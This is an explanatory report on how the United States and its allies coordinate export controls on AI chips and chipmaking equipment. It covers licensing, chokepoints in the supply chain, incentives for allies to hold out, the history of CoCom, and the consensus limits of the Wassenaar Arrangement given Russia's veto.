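# Multilateral and unilateral export controls on AI technology: how allies coordinate

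## What export controls are, and who supplies what in the AI chip supply chain

An export control is a rule that forbids sending goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. The controls that matter most for artificial intelligence cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. These include the chips that train and run AI models and the machines that make those chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to both. But companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany also supply goods and services that AI chipmakers cannot easily do without, so the effect of American controls depends partly on what other governments do.

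How much an export control depends on foreign suppliers varies with its purpose. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a Congressional Research Service report, found three practical purposes for American controls. The most common is to keep a foreign buyer from getting an item. Some controls aim only to keep American firms from supplying it, even if the buyer can get it elsewhere, such as a 1974 rule on selling voice-print analysers to governments that jailed dissidents. Others signal disapproval, partly by giving up the sale. Foreign competitors undermine a control most when it aims to keep the buyer from getting the item. Even then, Casey adds, the control may raise the buyer's costs by shrinking the supply.

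### How a licence works

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs dual-use controls. An exporter first looks for its product on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number and describes items by their characteristics and use. A product that fits no entry is labelled EAR99. These products are mostly low-technology consumer goods and often need no licence. The exporter then checks the destination against a chart of countries, where an X means that this type of item needs a licence for that country.

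The firm must also screen the buyer and ask what the buyer will do with the product, because sales to certain users or for certain uses need a licence even when the item otherwise would not. Some sales qualify for a licence exception, a standing permission with conditions. For the rest, the firm applies to BIS for a licence. Its officials weigh the item, the destination, the use and the reliability of each party, and often consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy.

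The outcome of a licence application depends heavily on the review policy, the starting point from which officials judge it. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve, whereas case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. In January 2026, BIS moved certain advanced AI chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review with strict conditions, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's note *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Exporters still needed a licence for those chips, but they now had a real prospect of getting one.

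Two governments can therefore list the same machine but control it quite differently. A licence requirement with a presumption of denial is close to a ban. When Japan introduced controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, Reuters reported that the country would not apply such a presumption.

### Four kinds of control

Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston sort American controls on AI technology into four kinds in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

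A list-based control applies to specific items. In October 2022, BIS added four entries to its list, covering high-performance chips and related chipmaking equipment and software. None of these entries came from an international agreement. An exporter of such a chip has to check the list first.

An end-user control restricts sales to particular buyers. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies, institutions and people who need a licence to receive American goods, and it includes Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and AI chips. A buyer can get around the control by trading under another name. CSIS recounts that for years the United States blocked chip sales to customers with open ties to the Chinese military but allowed sales of the same chips to commercial firms, and shell companies bought them for the military. In September 2025, BIS tried to narrow a related gap with a rule covering any firm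 at least half owned by listed parties. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS suspended the rule within two months, during trade talks with China, and moved its effective date to 10 November 2026.

An end-use control depends on how a good will be used, so it can cover goods that appear on no list. The October 2022 rules required a licence for items that would help to make advanced chips in China, so an ordinary spare part may need a licence if it is going to an advanced chip plant there. BIS defined advanced chips by manufacturing generation, which the industry labels in nanometres (the smaller the number, the more advanced the chip). The definition covered processors at 16 nanometres or below, DRAM (a computer's working memory) at 18 nanometres or below, and flash storage with 128 layers or more. BIS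 has since revised it twice.

A services control applies to what people do. Under the same October 2022 rules, American citizens and firms need a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even when no American product is involved. An American engineer would need one, for example, to maintain a foreign-made machine in such a plant. The legal basis for this control is contentious. It relies on a power concerning weapons of mass destruction, and BIS reasoned that help with advanced chips "could involve 'support' for" such weapons. None of the allied governments that CSIS surveyed interprets its own law that way.

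Any of these controls can be countrywide, covering all sales of an item to a country instead of only sales to named firms or for named uses. The American ban on selling high-end AI chips to China became countrywide in October 2022, largely because buyers had used shell companies to evade the narrower version. Allied governments can generally impose list-based controls, but they have much less power to impose the other three kinds. The European Union, for instance, has no counterpart to the Entity List and has to use sanctions law to block sales to a particular company.

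### Who supplies what

Engineers first design an AI chip with specialised software. A contract manufacturer, or foundry, then builds the chips on discs of silicon called wafers. Its machines lay down a very thin film (deposition), print a circuit pattern on it with light (lithography) and carve the pattern into the material (etching), repeating this cycle many times. The finished processor goes into a package with stacks of fast memory. The consulting firm Accenture estimated that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the chip reaches its final customer.

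A step in the supply chain is a chokepoint when so few companies supply it that they can deny it to a buyer. Market shares are a rough guide to which steps are chokepoints. For equipment, the best public figures come from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which used revenue that companies report to a market-research firm. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, provides shares for design software, and its *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) covers contract manufacturing. The memory figures are from Counterpoint Research (2026).

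| Step | Largest suppliers | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys (US) 31%, Cadence (US) 30%, Siemens (Germany) 13% | 2024 | TrendForce |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | 2024 | CSET |
| Deposition machines | US 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% | 2024 | CSET |
| Dry-etching machines | US 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% | 2024 | CSET |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) 50%, Samsung (South Korea) 33%, Micron (US) 18% | April–June 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
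| Contract manufacture, all chips | TSMC (Taiwan) 72.5%, Samsung (South Korea) 5.9%, SMIC (China) 5.4% | April–June 2026 | TrendForce |

The United States is strongest in chip design. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, attributes the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity to chips from five designers, four American (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) and one Chinese (Huawei). Washington has also used design software as leverage, reportedly ordering the three leading vendors in late May 2025 to stop selling to China without a licence, although Synopsys and Cadence were soon restoring access. This leverage may weaken. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* describes a slow decline in the American share of design and design software. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* points out that software is easier to pass on than a machine, and many countries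 already design processors.

Lithography is the tightest chokepoint. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, as TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* confirms. Japan's Nikon is a second supplier of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, with 9% of the market for the most capable type, according to Lin's figures from about 2021. DUV machines still matter because China's SMIC is widely reported to have used them to make seven-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones. China has barely begun to replace either generation. Its main lithography firm had 4% of the market for one older type of machine in 2024, and CSET put the country's gain across lithography since 2019 at close to zero.

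Chipmakers need more than Dutch lithography machines to print circuits. A lithography machine works alongside a track, a machine that coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical. Two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, made 96% of tracks, by Lin's figures. Another Japanese firm, Lasertec, has a near-monopoly on machines that inspect EUV photomasks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern, according to The Machine Behind AI, an anonymous online guide to the industry. Japan therefore has more control over advanced lithography than its 17% share of lithography machines suggests.

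American firms, chiefly Applied Materials and Lam Research, lead in deposition and etching tools, and Tokyo Electron is their main Japanese rival. Between 2019 and 2024, Chinese firms' share of the deposition market rose from 2% to 7%, and their share of the dry etching market rose by nine percentage points. CSET thinks export controls almost certainly contributed to these gains, since Chinese chipmakers that cannot buy advanced foreign tools have more reason to buy and develop domestic ones. But China had less than 1% of the market for atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film atom by atom and matters most for the newest chips. CSET also warns against inferring technical ability from market share, which lags innovation.

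AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that feed them data quickly. Two South Korean companies supply more than four fifths of it and Micron supplies the rest. Counterpoint Research lists no Chinese producer of high-bandwidth memory, but in the overall DRAM market, China's CXMT reached a 10% share in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4% a year earlier.

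Chip manufacturing depends heavily on Taiwan. TSMC has a 72.5% share of contract production across all types of chips, and AI processors have kept its 3-nanometre and 4- and 5-nanometre production lines full. SMIC has nearly caught up with Samsung in revenue, but TrendForce attributes SMIC's recent growth to parts for personal computers and server networking, and to chips that support AI processors. SMIC's rising share is therefore weak evidence that it can make AI processors in large numbers.

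Since a chipmaker needs every one of these steps, a government that fully controlled just one could in principle stop production. The Dutch government comes closest, through EUV lithography. Most other steps have suppliers in two or three countries. If only the United States refuses to sell dry-etching machines, Japanese firms, which have 29% of the market, can take some of the orders, and Chinese firms can take others. American firms hold 86% of the market for physical vapour deposition, one branch of deposition, but the Chinese company Naura went from 1% to 10% of it in five years. The foreign direct product rule lets the United States apply its controls to some foreign-made goods produced with American technology. For other foreign-made goods, it needs the consent of the Dutch, Japanese, South Korean, Taiwanese or German government, depending on the machine.

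### Unilateral, plurilateral and multilateral controls

An export control is unilateral if one country adopts it without an agreement that others will match it. The terms for joint controls are less settled. In everyday speech, "multilateral" describes anything with more than two parties. Casey explains that since the 1990s, specialists have reserved the word for arrangements that are relatively open and have many, often diverse, members. They call a small, closed group with similar interests "plurilateral," a term borrowed from trade negotiations. CoCom, the Cold War body through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to communist countries, was plurilateral by present usage, but its full name, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, reflects the older usage.

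Casey divides past and present coordination into three types. The multilateral type is the conditionally open institution, which any state may ask to join if it accepts published conditions, and which does not formally target any country. Four exist today: the Nuclear Suppliers Group (which Casey counts together with a related committee), the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use items. They have standing technical groups and yearly meetings, and many non-members use their lists. Because these institutions are open, their members may have opposing security interests.

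Restricted institutions admit only chosen states, so they can target a particular country. CoCom, whose members were most NATO countries, Japan and Australia, was a restricted institution. Its members kept it secret until 1953, partly to shield governments from criticism at home. They dissolved it in 1994, and no other restricted institution has replaced it.

In ad hoc coordination, governments negotiate over a specific, temporary aim without a standing institution, and each then adopts its own rules. The United States did this even while CoCom existed, working with Japan from 1984 on supercomputer exports and going beyond what CoCom controlled. Other examples are the controls on Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the American efforts to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Governments can pick their partners and act quickly this way, but they have no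 permanent body to update control lists as technology changes.

All three types have so far been informal. No government has made a legally binding international commitment to coordinate its export controls, so American presidents have never sought formal approval from Congress to take part in them. CoCom's agreements were not legally binding, and Wassenaar's lists are not either. Each government has to write the agreed controls into its own rules, decide on licences and police its exporters, and it can later loosen any of these without breaking a treaty.

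## Why one country's controls leak, and why allies hesitate to join

A control leaks when the buyer can get the same product, or a good substitute, from another country. Specialists call this foreign availability. When a tight control stops a sale and a foreign competitor makes it instead, the competitor is backfilling. The country that imposed the control then loses business without denying the buyer much.

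Items can leak even when no foreign company makes them, because a dealer in a third country can buy them lawfully and re-export them to the real customer. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025), a study of what CoCom's history implies for controls on China, describes Chinese firms buying chips through dummy companies in India, Taiwan and Singapore. The United States can forbid such resale but needs the third country's officials to catch it. Casey therefore thinks coordination may be necessary even for products with no foreign source.

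Lost sales also weaken the exporter in later years. Chip and equipment companies pay for much of their research out of current sales, so losing business to a foreign rival shifts research money to that rival. Customers may also start to avoid American suppliers. Casey quotes a House committee that complained in 1983 that foreign buyers had begun to avoid American products, especially for large projects that need years of servicing and spare parts.

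In 1969, Congress began requiring presidents to consider foreign availability before imposing an export control. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a 1988 amendment barred unilateral national security controls except on items with no foreign availability. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, codified in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, is less strict. It states that "Export controls that are multilateral are most effective" and that unilateral controls on widely available items are generally less effective. The president must seek matching controls from other governments but can impose controls without them.

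### An illustrative example

Suppose a buyer wants 100 interchangeable machines and would have bought 40 from companies in country A and 30 each from companies in countries B and C. A stops selling, and B and C replace 75% of its sales by delivering 30 extra machines, so the buyer ends up with 90. A has given up 40 sales to deny the buyer 10 machines.

Suppose country A sells 40 of the 100 machines a buyer purchases, and countries B and C sell the rest. If A stops selling and its rivals replace 30 of its 40 sales, the buyer is denied only 10 machines, so A loses four sales for every machine denied. This ratio depends only on the fraction of A's sales that rivals replace. If that fraction is r, A loses 1/(1 − r) sales per machine denied, which is two when r is 50%, four at 75% and ten at 90%. A larger market share increases both A's lost sales and the number of machines denied, but doesn't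 change the ratio. If B and C stop selling too, A still loses 40 sales, but the buyer is denied all 100 machines.

A's 40% share of productive capacity is also too small to make the remaining 90 machines more expensive. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, cites trade theory showing that when goods are interchangeable, a country needs more than half of the productive capacity to worsen the target's terms of trade.

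The outcome changes if each country makes a different machine and a factory needs all of them. If A refuses to sell, the whole factory stops, even if A supplies only a few of its machines. B and C cannot replace A's machines because neither makes them. They also lose sales, since an idle factory has no use for their machines. They gain nothing by staying out of the control, but they have good reason to press A to relent or to learn to make A's machine themselves.

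Real chip factories involve both cases. EUV lithography is close to the second, while etching and much of deposition are closer to the first. The cases also overlap, because a chipmaker without the best machine can sometimes manage with an older one. Lind and Mastanduno report that SMIC has reached 5 nanometres with its DUV machines, though a much smaller share of its chips is usable than at TSMC. An existing factory can also keep running after a supplier withdraws, until it needs that supplier's parts or service.

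### The case for acting alone

A country with a monopoly on an item can deny it without any other country's consent. In 2022 many people thought the United States had such a monopoly because it dominated chip-design software and some equipment. *The Illusion of Controls* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) described and disputed this view, arguing that governments cannot easily turn supply chains into weapons. Market shares support that doubt for most equipment, but less so for design software.

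Acting alone is also fast, because no partner can veto an American rule or weaken it in negotiations. A control on a technology that changes every year or two may achieve little if it arrives three years late. The strongest argument for going first is that others may follow. Casey notes that a government can use a control to signal to "likeminded, but otherwise hesitant" suppliers, and he gives the October 2022 chip rules as an example of an American first move. Within four months, the press reported that Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to similar restrictions.

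Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, offers some statistical evidence that costly sanctions attract cooperation. Across 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945, costly sanctions went together with high levels of cooperation. Usually one government leads, and the others are tempted to benefit from its sanctions without giving up their own trade. The leader tries to win them over with threats or with promises of benefits on other matters, which work only if the others believe it will follow through. They have more reason to believe a leader that has publicly taken on heavy costs, because backing down would embarrass it. Martin's data cannot show how often a first move fails to draw others in, and she notes that such data omit cases in which every government waited for another to begin.

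Controls leak when one country imposes them before its allies do. Lind and Mastanduno report that Chinese firms stockpiled chips, lithography machines and chemicals in the months between the American announcement and the allies' own rules. Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce, went further in a 2020 paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, arguing that slow or weak multilateral agreement does not justify unilateral controls, because a national security control is effective only if allied countries apply it too. He is right about interchangeable goods, but his condition is too strict for a machine that only one country makes.

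### What an ally gains by holding out

In the example of the interchangeable machines, A has stopped selling, and B and C must each decide whether to stop too. Both want the buyer to have fewer machines, but they also want the sales. If both keep selling, they sell 45 machines each, and the buyer is 10 short of the 100 it wants. If both stop, the buyer gets none. If only one stops, the other can supply 80 machines in this example.

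Each ally's choice depends on how much it values denial, measured by how many of its own sales it would give up to deny the buyer one machine. Suppose that number is 0.6 for one ally. If both allies stop selling, the buyer is denied 100 machines, which is worth 60 sales to this ally. If both sell, it gets 45 sales plus denial worth 6 sales, or 51 in total, so it would rather that both stopped. But if it sells while the other stops, it gets 80 sales plus denial worth 12, or 92 in total. If it stops while the other sells, it gets only the denial worth 12.

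| Own sales an ally would give up to deny one machine | What happens |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 0.5 | Both sell, and both prefer it that way |
| 0.5 to 1 | Both would be better off if both stopped, yet each gains by selling whatever the other does |
| 1 to 4.5 | Each stops if it expects the other to stop, and sells if it expects the other to sell |
| More than 4.5 | Each stops whatever the other does |

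Between 0.5 and 1, the allies are in a prisoners' dilemma. Reassurance will not help there, because an ally gains most from selling when it is certain its partner won't. Someone has to change the payoffs by penalizing sales or compensating allies for stopping them. Between 1 and 4.5, the obstacle is mistrust, and good information about what the other ally is doing may be enough to overcome it.

Allies differ widely in how much they care about denying China technology. In Lind and Mastanduno's account, Japan has a territorial dispute with China and a long history of conflict with it, and has moved closer to Washington. South Korea and Taiwan fear antagonising China and being drawn into a war between the two powers. The Netherlands and Germany face no direct threat from China. All of them have a lot to lose from restricting trade with China. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded 10% of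 the CoCom countries' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The chairman of South Korea's SK Hynix said his company would not recover from giving up the Chinese market.

Allies that join also risk retaliation, which the example leaves out. China supplies most of the world's graphite, antimony, germanium and gallium, and has repeatedly cut off exports of such minerals to punish the United States for its controls. It has also told South Korea that it will withhold rare earths if Korean firms sell equipment containing them to American military contractors. A government that stays out of the control keeps its sales and may also avoid retaliation.

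### When cooperation holds

When Drezner wrote, at least four studies had found that sanctions worked best when the governments imposing them cooperated least. He looked for the reason in a standard data set covering 1914 to 1990, and the evidence pointed to coalitions breaking down after they had formed. He found little support for two other explanations: that governments seek partners mainly in the hardest disputes, or that coalitions commit themselves to demands too rigid to allow a settlement. Cooperation helped when an international organisation backed the sanctions, but without that backing, more cooperation won significantly smaller concessions than one country acting alone.

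Other exporters undermined the American embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union, which followed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Eight days after President Carter announced the embargo, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised not to exploit it. A few days later the Soviets offered Argentina 25% above the market price, and Argentina withdrew its promise. Australia and then Canada increased their own sales. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain in 1980, and President Reagan lifted the embargo soon after taking office. Every partner had wanted the Soviet Union punished, but once one withdrew, the others had less reason to hold back.

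Drezner's result may not fully apply to chips, because he measured whether a target gave in to a demand, whereas most controls on AI technology aim to keep something from the buyer. His findings on economic losses are more relevant to that aim. Targets lost more when countries cooperated more, and the backing of an organisation added only a little. A shaky coalition may therefore deny a buyer more than one country could, even if it is bad at forcing a change of policy. The evidence is thin, since only ten of his 110 cases involved significant cooperation.

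In Drezner's account, international organisations help mainly by keeping governments from changing their minds. They can channel payments to wavering members, as the coalition against Iraq did for Jordan and Turkey. Their regular meetings reassure each member that the rest are holding firm, and a minister under pressure from exporters can point to a commitment. Small organisations such as the European Union may also win their members' cooperation more easily than large ones such as the United Nations, according to a theory that Bryan Early developed with Robert Spice and describes in Cato Unbound's *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success of Economic Sanctions* (2014).

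CoCom was small and met regularly, and its decisions applied to all members at once. Lind and Mastanduno judge that it worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its list was narrow. In the 1970s, as relations with Moscow improved, members requested thousands of exceptions a year. Washington asked for more exceptions, and the others followed. The Japanese firm Toshiba Machine turned down Soviet orders for advanced milling machines until it learned that French firms were selling similar ones. With Norway's Kongsberg, it then supplied machines that the Soviets used to make quieter submarine propellers.

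The allies also disagreed about what the controls were for. Mastanduno (1990), in *CoCom and American Export Control Policy*, traces the quarrels to different stakes in trade with the East and different views of whether restricting it did any good. American officials generally wanted broader controls. They also used controls to punish Soviet conduct unrelated to military technology, which CoCom partners resented. In 1987, a National Academies panel thought the multilateral system was essential to denying the Soviet Union strategic goods, but found that some of Washington's additional controls had become major irritants among allies.

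Lind and Mastanduno see the same risk today. Their examples include two US measures from 2025: a brief restriction on design software, and an April restriction on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules. By August the United States had reversed both, reportedly in exchange for easier access to Chinese minerals. An ally that gives up sales for security has to wonder whether Washington will later trade the control away. Lind and Mastanduno expect cooperation on China to be harder than it was in CoCom, because the threat is less widely felt, the trade is much larger and no institution holds the members together. But the United States and its closest partners still make most of the technology, which favours cooperation as much as it did then.

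### What controls cost the country that imposes them

Commercial satellites are the standard cautionary example of unilateral controls. In 1998, after two American companies had allegedly helped China work out why its rockets had failed, Congress moved satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for arms exports, where they stayed until 2014. Very few other countries treated satellites as weapons. In 2002 the French company Alcatel began to advertise "ITAR-free" satellites, which it could sell without waiting for an American licence.

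In a survey used in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), 202 American space companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006 because of export controls. The government had denied fewer than 1% of licence applications, so the companies mostly blamed delay. The American share of satellite manufacturing revenue had also fallen, from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05, a figure that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) repeated.

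Hoffner (2020) argues in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* that this story is greatly overstated. The American share was already recovering by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while satellites were still under ITAR. The comparison with 1996–98 is also misleading, because the industry books revenue in the year of launch, and many satellites launched in those years were ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR also applied. The later fall coincided with the collapse of the dot-com boom, which bankrupted several satellite operators. Investigators also found that the best-selling "ITAR-free" satellite model contained American parts whose makers had failed to get licences.

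Alcatel's market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, according to The Space Review. But its first ITAR-free satellite was launched only in April 2005, so if those shares count revenue, they cannot reflect the new product. Hoffner concedes that the American share might have risen higher without the controls, and that licensing costs hold the industry back. The survey is decent evidence that slow licensing lost individual sales, although the respondents had an interest in looser rules. It is much weaker evidence that the controls created lasting foreign competitors.

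Estimates of the total loss vary widely even for this one industry. The 2007 survey implies about $588 million a year. A trade association put the loss at $21 billion for 1999 to 2009, or roughly $2 billion a year, according to Breaking Defense. For the whole economy, Casey cites a review from 2000 in which estimates of the direct cost of export controls ranged from 0.007% to 0.2% of American GDP. GDP was then about $10 trillion, so that range is $700 million to $20 billion a year. Longer-term effects, such as lost innovation, were even harder to estimate, according to the review.

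Chip suppliers' losses are also hard to estimate. Boston Consulting Group argued in March 2020 that restricting trade with China could end American leadership in semiconductors, but that was before the countrywide controls existed. Lind and Mastanduno report that Chinese firms had ordered more than $5 billion of Nvidia chips for 2023–24. That figure gives some idea of the sales at stake, but it overstates the loss if Nvidia could sell the same scarce chips to other customers. A toolmaker with spare capacity and few other buyers could not make up lost sales this way.

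## The Wassenaar Arrangement and the limits of consensus

Since 1949, the main supplier countries have agreed on common lists of what to withhold, to try to stop buyers from getting around one country's controls by going to another. They did so first in CoCom and, since 1996, in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 members. Both bodies have required every member to agree before a list can change. Cold War allies could work under this rule, though often with bad temper, but agreement is much harder in Wassenaar because Russia is a member.

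### CoCom's secret lists and its veto over sales

In 1949 Britain and France, worried by Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb, began negotiating with other European governments over which goods to keep from the East. American officials were happy to let them lead because, as Casey explains, they thought this made the talks more likely to succeed. By January 1950, nine countries had agreed on lists and set up the committee: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Denmark and Norway. Membership later grew to 17.

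CoCom's experts drafted detailed lists of goods. They also exchanged information about exports, so each ally could see whether the others were restricting theirs. The members never published the lists, so researchers had to reconstruct them by comparing national lists. Secrecy let European governments deny taking part if Moscow threatened to retaliate.

CoCom also gave its members power over one another's individual sales. A government that wanted to let a company sell certain advanced goods to a communist country had to ask for a "general exception", which any other member could refuse. To prevent undercutting, if one member had denied a licence for a product and destination, the others could not grant one. Its partners noticed that the United States both requested and vetoed more exceptions than any other member.

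Yet CoCom had no formal means of enforcement. Its best-known failure, the Toshiba and Kongsberg sale, involved milling machines that the members had already agreed to control. CoCom depended on the Japanese and Norwegian authorities to stop the sale, and it could not punish the companies afterwards.

Members agreed most readily when they felt threatened. The Korean War and the first Soviet atomic bomb led to a wide embargo in the early 1950s, but by the middle of the decade the Europeans had won a shorter list. A wide embargo cost the United States less than it cost them, because annual US exports to Eastern Europe had already fallen from $350 million in 1947 to under $10 million in 1952.

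After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many allies thought CoCom stood in the way of bringing Russia and its neighbours into the world economy. Western Europe had little reason to keep up an embargo without a military threat. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's official history, the 17 members agreed in November 1993 to end CoCom, and it closed on 31 March 1994. They kept using its lists as a basis for their national controls until new lists took effect in November 1996.

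### A successor with Russia inside

The members of the new body welcomed Russia in September 1995, together with the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. They had trouble reaching consensus from the start. Delegates suspended the first plenary in April 1996 because they could not agree on every issue, and needed a second session in July to approve the founding text. By then there were 33 founding states.

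The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) reprints a text in which the members declared that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states" and promised not to impede genuine civilian trade. Their stated aim was to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of weapons by making governments more open and responsible about what they export. John Holum, a senior American official, told a Senate committee in 2000 that "Wassenaar is not and cannot be COCOM."

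In practice, the founders had some countries in mind. Lynn Davis, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said in 1996 that every participant had a national policy against supplying arms and sensitive technology to the militaries of Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. Washington insisted that new members have such policies too. Members could agree on this because none of the four countries belonged to the arrangement. They cannot reach a similar understanding about Russia, which is a member and would have to consent.

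An applicant to the Wassenaar Arrangement must produce or export arms or industrial equipment, follow the main non-proliferation treaties and regimes, and run fully effective export controls. Every existing member must then agree to admit it, and states that fall short cannot join as observers. India, which joined in 2017, is the newest member. China applied in the 2000s, but members had doubts about its record on proliferation, and Beijing gradually lost interest. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* points out that Singapore, Israel and Taiwan, where TSMC is based, are also outside the arrangement.

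### From proposal to national law

Wassenaar has one list for munitions and one for dual-use items. The electronics category of the dual-use list covers chips and the equipment for making them. Two shorter lists, called Sensitive and Very Sensitive, contain the dual-use items that members watch most closely.

A change to a list begins when a member government proposes a new entry, a different technical threshold or a deletion. Specialists from the member states then examine it in the Experts Group. They consider four things:

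- whether buyers can get the item from countries outside the arrangement
- whether governments can effectively control its export
- whether they can describe it clearly and objectively
- whether another regime already controls it.

The first of these is foreign availability again. A lithography machine that only Dutch and Japanese companies make would easily meet this test, since both countries are members. The requirement for an objective description is harder to meet for AI technology. A customs officer can check a machine against a measurement, but experts first have to agree on the threshold, and engineers may soon make it obsolete.

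If the experts agree on a text, it goes to the plenary, which normally meets in Vienna each year around the start of December. The plenary adopts only what every member accepts. Each government then changes its national rules. In the United States, BIS amends the Commerce Control List. The European Union bases its common control list on the lists of Wassenaar and the other regimes.

This process can take up to three years for a new technology, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, which attributes the delay to the need for unanimity and the single yearly plenary. For example, if a government made a proposal in spring 2027 and one delegation still objected to a threshold that December, the proposal would have to wait until December 2028. Another objection then would delay it to December 2029. Companies would not face a new licence requirement until governments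 had changed their national rules, some months later.

### What each government still decides for itself

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text, each member decides for itself whether to approve or refuse an export of a listed item. Members tell one another about certain sales they have refused, but a refusal does not oblige other members to refuse. For items on the two sensitive lists, a member that approves an essentially identical sale within three years of another's refusal must inform the rest, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60. The government that refused first may therefore learn of the competing sale only after its partner has approved it. CoCom's rule against undercutting would have barred the partner from approving the sale.

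China's purchases of chipmaking equipment in the 1990s show how much this discretion matters. When China launched Project 909, a programme to build its own chip industry, companies in Japan, the Netherlands and Germany quickly sold it sensitive machines. William Reinsch, a trade specialist at CSIS, recalls that American officials were still discussing whether to license US companies' sales. Russia did not cause this problem, and removing it from Wassenaar would not solve it, because allies that disagree about China can sell to it even when the control list is up to date.

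### Two controls on the same transistor

In December 2021, Wassenaar's members agreed to control software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors. A transistor's gate switches the current on and off. In this design it surrounds the channel that carries the current, which reduces leakage as transistors get smaller. Chipmakers use the design in their most advanced processes, so it matters for future AI processors.

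The software suited the regime well because the three leading vendors are all based in member countries. Members reached the agreement in a year without an ordinary plenary. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) describes the 2022 meeting as the first since 2019, because of the pandemic. BIS wrote the control into American rules in August 2022, about eight months after the agreement, and American vendors then needed a licence to send the software to China. The decision required consensus, so Russia had accepted it only about two months before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

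In September 2024, BIS instead used a US national rule to control other technology related to the same transistors. The rule also covered quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). Several other members had already introduced their own controls on some of these technologies, or did so soon afterwards. Officials and analysts call this kind of cooperation without Russia "Wassenaar minus one".

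SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, attributes the change mainly to Russia. In a paper published during the 2026 G7 summit, it reported that Russia had been vetoing new entries in Wassenaar and in the missile and nuclear technology regimes, to which it also belongs. Wassenaar's members have failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022. They discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing there, then adopted them nationally or through the EU.

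Russia probably does not account for every failure. SIPRI notes that negotiations over new entries were often lengthy even without a Russian veto. Reinsch has testified that governments struggle to agree on controls beyond a few items such as fissile material and stealth technology. Members deliberate in private, so outsiders cannot tell which proposals would have passed without Russia. But many members later adopted similar controls of their own, which suggests they had largely agreed on the substance.

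### What the plenaries still achieve

Members have kept updating the lists since the invasion, and the plenary chairs reported changes in 2023, 2024, and again in 2025, when Japan held the chair. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members meeting on 3 and 4 December revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders, and ceramic composites. They removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and lighting systems, which they no longer consider militarily significant.

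This is useful maintenance. An outdated entry makes companies apply for licences they should not need, and a vague one lets governments interpret the same control differently. But none of the changes the chair named concerned AI chips or the machines that make them. The chair gave only examples, so there may have been smaller changes in those areas, but the chair would probably have mentioned a major new control on chips.

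South Korea became chair for 2026. The year's plenary was planned for Vienna in December and was also meant to mark the arrangement's thirtieth anniversary. No statement of the outcome appears to have been public by 5 December 2026.

### Why Russia cannot be expelled

Wassenaar's founders wrote rules for admitting members but none for removing them. Inside U.S. Trade's *BIS considering ‘what comes next’ for multilateral export control regimes* quotes a U.S. Commerce Department official acknowledging that no removal rule exists. The members could add one only by consensus, so Russia could block it, and CSIS sees no prospect of Russia voting for its own removal.

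Russia is also unlikely to leave voluntarily. CSIS thinks Russia values the international standing that membership brings. Membership also lets it block proposals that might harm its economy or security. If it left, it would lose that veto while other governments went on writing the rules.

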